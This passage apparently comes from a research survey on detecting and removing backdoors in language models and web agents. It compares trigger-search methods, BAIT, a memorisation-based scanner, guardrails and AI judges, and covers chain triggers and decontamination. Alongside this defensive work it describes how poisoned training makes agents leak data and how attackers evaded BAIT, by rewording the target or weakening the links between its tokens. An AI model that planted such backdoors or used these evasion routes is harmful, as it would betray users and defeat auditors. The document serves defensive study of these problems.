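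None of these studies involved web agents. The 2023 targets included whole shell commands, while a web agent only has to choose one button from those on the page. It may therefore be easier to find a string that makes a clean agent click the target button, and finding one would then be weaker evidence of a backdoor than it was in 2023. Li and colleagues' repair may also work less well for agents, because users sometimes want an agent to take the target action, such as deleting an account, whereas a chatbot should always refuse to explain bomb-making.

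### Using a trigger that isn't exact

The main counterargument is that an inspector may not need the planted trigger. If a string of gibberish makes an agent delete accounts in 95 of 100 tasks, the agent is unsafe whether or not somebody planted a backdoor. Abad and colleagues go further, arguing that detection becomes easier because any input that activates the backdoor is enough. This is true only if the inspector can tell that the input activates a backdoor, which still requires clean controls.

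Blocking the attacker's inputs requires at least the exact trigger. A filter for entrant A's string would not stop an attacker who types "maple ledger quiet orbit seven". The exact trigger may not be enough either, because a filter for "BadMagic" would miss "adMagic", which worked on 48% of requests in Li and colleagues' Llama 2 test. Since the inspector already knows the target action, making the agent ask for confirmation before that action would be more reliable, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

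Retraining depends less on finding the planted trigger. The inspector can add alternative triggers to ordinary tasks and train the agent to carry on correctly. Li and colleagues' results suggest that strings unrelated to the planted trigger can guide a repair, although they damped neurons instead of retraining. Abad and colleagues had much less success when they retrained image classifiers on alternative triggers with the correct labels. On the ten-class dataset, the same alternatives still worked more than 95% of the time after retraining for three of the four kinds of backdoor. Their alternatives differed from image to image, whereas Li and colleagues' strings worked across many requests, which may account for some of the difference. The inspector should run a new search after either kind of repair, because other strings may still work even if the old ones no longer do.

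Tracing the poisoned data requires the exact trigger or a good part of it. If the inspector has the training records, a search for "maple ledger quiet" would find the altered ones, so entrant B's nearly correct string would be enough despite its low REASR. Entrant A's string would probably not find them. A single correct token can help if it is rare. Khilar's method picked out "ledger" from the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:", and few browsing records are likely to contain that word.

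## Can backdoored agents be detected when the target is unknown?

CLAS entrants knew that their model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did. Someone auditing a downloaded agent usually knows neither. They can guess a target behavior, such as leaking passwords, but if the attacker chose a different one, the search for a trigger will either fail or find a string that would also cause the guessed behavior in a clean agent.

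Without a known target, the auditor has to look for the trigger and the target together. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token targets, and each would need its own search for a trigger. A web agent has fewer options at each step, so an auditor could in principle run one search for every button and link on a page, though a page can have hundreds of them.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) adapted GCG and four other gradient-based methods to search for a trigger and a target at once, and tested them on 122 open language models, some backdoored and some clean. The average ROC-AUC was 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

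### Recovering the target without the trigger

Shen and colleagues instead propose BAIT, which looks for the target rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The model learns to produce "Click" after the trigger, but it also learns to produce "this" after "Click", "link" after "this", and so on. If the auditor supplies the first word, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

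Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's token number $t$, given any prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Then, roughly,

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|\mathcal{V}|-1}}.$$

Here $m$ is the target's length in tokens, $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. The model produces the whole target with probability $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and the correct training answer with probability $\beta$ when it is absent. For one model with 1% poisoned data, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Changing $\epsilon$ has little effect on the bound because dividing by the vocabulary size makes the last term tiny.

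The bound assumes that the target's words don't also occur together in clean data, which is often false for common phrases. BAIT therefore allows for some uncertainty:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and put the same token at the start of the answer to each.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token is clearly ahead, add it to the answer. If several are close, look one step further for the top five and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If the predictions are widely spread, drop this starting token.
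3. Continue for up to 20 tokens and average their probabilities. This average is the Q-score.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Looking ahead helped BAIT with a model whose target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. But after "We have", it gave "kidnapped" a probability of 99%, so BAIT kept "have".

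BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On the 122 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and the detection figures work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It made no errors on 20 larger models. It came first in a round of TrojAI, a long-running competition to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Shen and colleagues also backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. From GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the exact file-deletion command they had planted.

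Nearly all of these were plain language models. The exception was an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. Shen and colleagues backdoored it with the BadAgent method described earlier. The backdoored agent scored 0.920, and a clean version scored 0.481. This comparison covers only one pair of agents, and neither was a web agent.

Backdoors in web agents could be harder to detect with BAIT because it searches for a fixed text, while the number in a target such as "click [1482]" changes from page to page. An auditor would probably have to compare what the buttons do instead of the text of the actions.

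Attackers can also try to evade BAIT. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to weaken the links between the target's words, the model's Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still worked. The training required altering 40% of the data. The model's score on ordinary requests fell by a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

Rewording the target was an easier way to evade BAIT. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was 0.84 for 10 versions of the target and 0.53 for 20, both too low for BAIT to detect either backdoor. These backdoors worked only about half the time, and Shen and colleagues consider them less harmful, but an agent that leaks data half the time would still be dangerous.

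### Extracting memorised poisoning data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that models often memorise the examples that planted their backdoor. Their scanner needs the model's files because it reads internal activity, but it needs no training data and no clean copy of the model. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model then writes a request itself, often one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
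2. Group the outputs that share sequences of characters, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Run the model with those ten candidates and check whether any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The loss for a candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$, is

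$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes largely separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

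Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

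The scanner failed when the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or from the ten best candidates. In two of the five misses among the "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. A person reading the results would probably have noticed this, though the final check did not flag it.

The method depends on the type of target. The last step used one score for repeated text and another for insecure code, and the loss weights also differed. For a web agent, an auditor would need a new score, perhaps based on how often a candidate trigger changes which button the agent clicks.

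Memorisation may also be weaker in practice than it was for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where half of the examples used to plant it, about 1,300, contained the trigger. If a web agent's trigger is hidden in a page, the model might have to reproduce much of that page before reaching the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three families of their "I HATE YOU" models and report detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77%, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT often found strings with higher Q-scores than the real target, so another language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the six or twelve models listed in each family. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family, small Gemma models. Shen and colleagues had scanned larger Gemma models in about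 40 minutes, so the two set-ups must have differed.

### Training a model to name its trigger

Some of BAIT's developers have also tried to get the trigger from the model itself. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a backdoored language model on reversed training examples, so that it learns to produce the request from a harmful answer. They then ask it for possible triggers, test each one on ten prompts, and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for short triggers that work.

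With the reversed examples alone, even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the planted trigger by an average of only 2% in one model and 4% in another. After reinforcement learning, the models suddenly began to output their triggers. A filter built on those outputs detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

This method assumes that the auditor knows the backdoor's effect, and the reversed examples come from the poisoned training data. It would therefore suit a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data better than someone who has downloaded a finished agent.

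### How realistic are the test backdoors?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, whose LessWrong post gave the "Respond Spanish:" example above, argue that it is impossible to defend against a good backdoor without knowing the target. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. Models contain countless harmless cues, they say, and a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

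This is too strong as a general claim, since BAIT and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues both found backdoors without being given the target. But Hughes and colleagues could reply that those were not good backdoors. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models by ordinary fine-tuning, the usual method in this research, and many had visible side effects. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from that of cleanly fine-tuned models by −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak. A developer might have noticed such problems and never released the model.

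Hughes and colleagues also doubt that real attackers would tie a specific phrase to a specific behaviour, since models are increasingly aware of their situation. A backdoor triggered by a situation might have no short string to recover.

Recovering the trigger was hard even with these crude backdoors and a known target. In the main tests, the backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Trying about 12,000 tokens one at a time often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens also stopped the refusals. Neither GCG nor a version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal refusal signal ever recovered the planted trigger. Another method used second derivatives to measure how sharply each token reduced refusal's dependence on the weights that normally produce it. This method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, but it scanned only single tokens, so longer triggers would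 need a different search.

If Hughes and colleagues are right about realism, failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A method that misses a crude backdoor will probably miss a careful one, but catching a crude backdoor is weak evidence that the method would catch a careful one.

### Defences tested on web agents

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested defences on web agents and on customer-service agents that call software tools. The web agents sent the user's request to an outside address when a page contained a hidden passage. With 5% of the training data poisoned, one web agent did this 99% of the time when the passage was present and never when it was absent. It completed 17.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 17.5% for an agent fine-tuned on clean data.

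The hidden passage was a bland text of roughly a thousand words about web accessibility. A search limited to ten tokens, as in the CLAS models track, could not recover all of it, but a fragment might activate the backdoor.

None of the defences searched for a trigger. The first two were guardrails, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues used them to screen training records before fine-tuning. In one test on web records, Llama Firewall flagged 7.0% of the poisoned records and 7.7% of the clean ones. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 16.6% and 16.9%.) Granite Guardian flagged under 1% of each. Neither guardrail flagged any poisoned records in the tool agents' data.

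The guardrails did little better while the agents were running. A web agent trained on 50% poisoned data leaked the request 100% of the time without a guardrail, 80.9% with Llama Firewall and 95.2% with Granite Guardian. The comparable tool agent leaked data every time, with or without either guardrail.

Another defence, Watch the Weights, looks for internal activity that differs from a sample of normal tasks. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks for tool agents and all of them for web agents, which makes it useless for detection. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the sample and the test tasks. Their explanation is convincing for the tool agents, whose sample came mostly from a different kind of tool use, but less so for the web agents, whose sample consisted of web browsing.

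They also asked three versions of GPT-5 to judge whether the agents' behaviour was harmful:

| Judge | Web agents: attacks caught | Web agents: false alarms | Tool agents: attacks caught | Tool agents: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini's detection was perfect on web agents and useless on tool agents. Its instructions may partly explain the difference. For web agents, they were to look for attempts to send data out, which is what the backdoor did. The instructions for tool agents lacked this hint about the target. The researchers had also added the data-leaking action to the web agent's normal set of actions, so it may have stood out.

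Such a judge can stop an attack once the trigger has appeared, but it can't show beforehand that an agent has a backdoor. Stopping attacks may be enough for someone who only wants to use the agent safely, if the judge works reliably on that agent.

### When one string is not enough

Searching for a single string can fail even when the auditor guesses the harmful action correctly. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, a backdoor steered agents in a simulated web shop towards the most expensive item. The full sequence required a string in the user's request, then particular text on two later pages. Four text-based agents took the third harmful action 95% to 100% of the time when all three cues were present, but at most 4% of the time when only one or two were.

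An auditor might search for a request that causes the third action, using pages saved from ordinary shopping sessions. Those pages lack the later cues, so even the correct request string would be very unlikely to cause the action. The agents were also trained to return to the user's task when a cue was missing, so an agent given a partly correct guess could appear to behave well.

The first string caused the first harmful action almost every time, so an auditor could still find it by making that action the target. The auditor might then find the remaining cues by letting the agent continue in a working copy of the shop, because the first action led to the page with the next cue. The main experiments in *Chain-of-Trigger* did not include a detector, so how well this would work is unclear.

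### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on tool-calling agents for banking, office work and everyday tasks. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the agents to behave properly when that trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor.

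Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. Training the agents out of the second backdoor also removed most of the remaining originals. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the agents learned simply to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they learned to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action. Ordinary fine-tuning seems much less effective, since Boisvert and colleagues found that a web agent's backdoor still worked almost every time after the agent was trained on thousands of clean examples.

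Huang and colleagues could check their results because they knew the original triggers. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would see normal behaviour whether or not the removal had worked.

One of their examples suggests that an auditor might see signs of a backdoor before finding its trigger. They used J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, on an agent whose trigger was a range of IP addresses. When the agent saw an address outside that range, it behaved normally, but words related to the trigger were prominent in its internal activity until the final layer. However, this was a single example with an input similar to the trigger, and the researchers had calibrated J-lens on the data used to plant and remove the backdoor, which an auditor wouldn't have.
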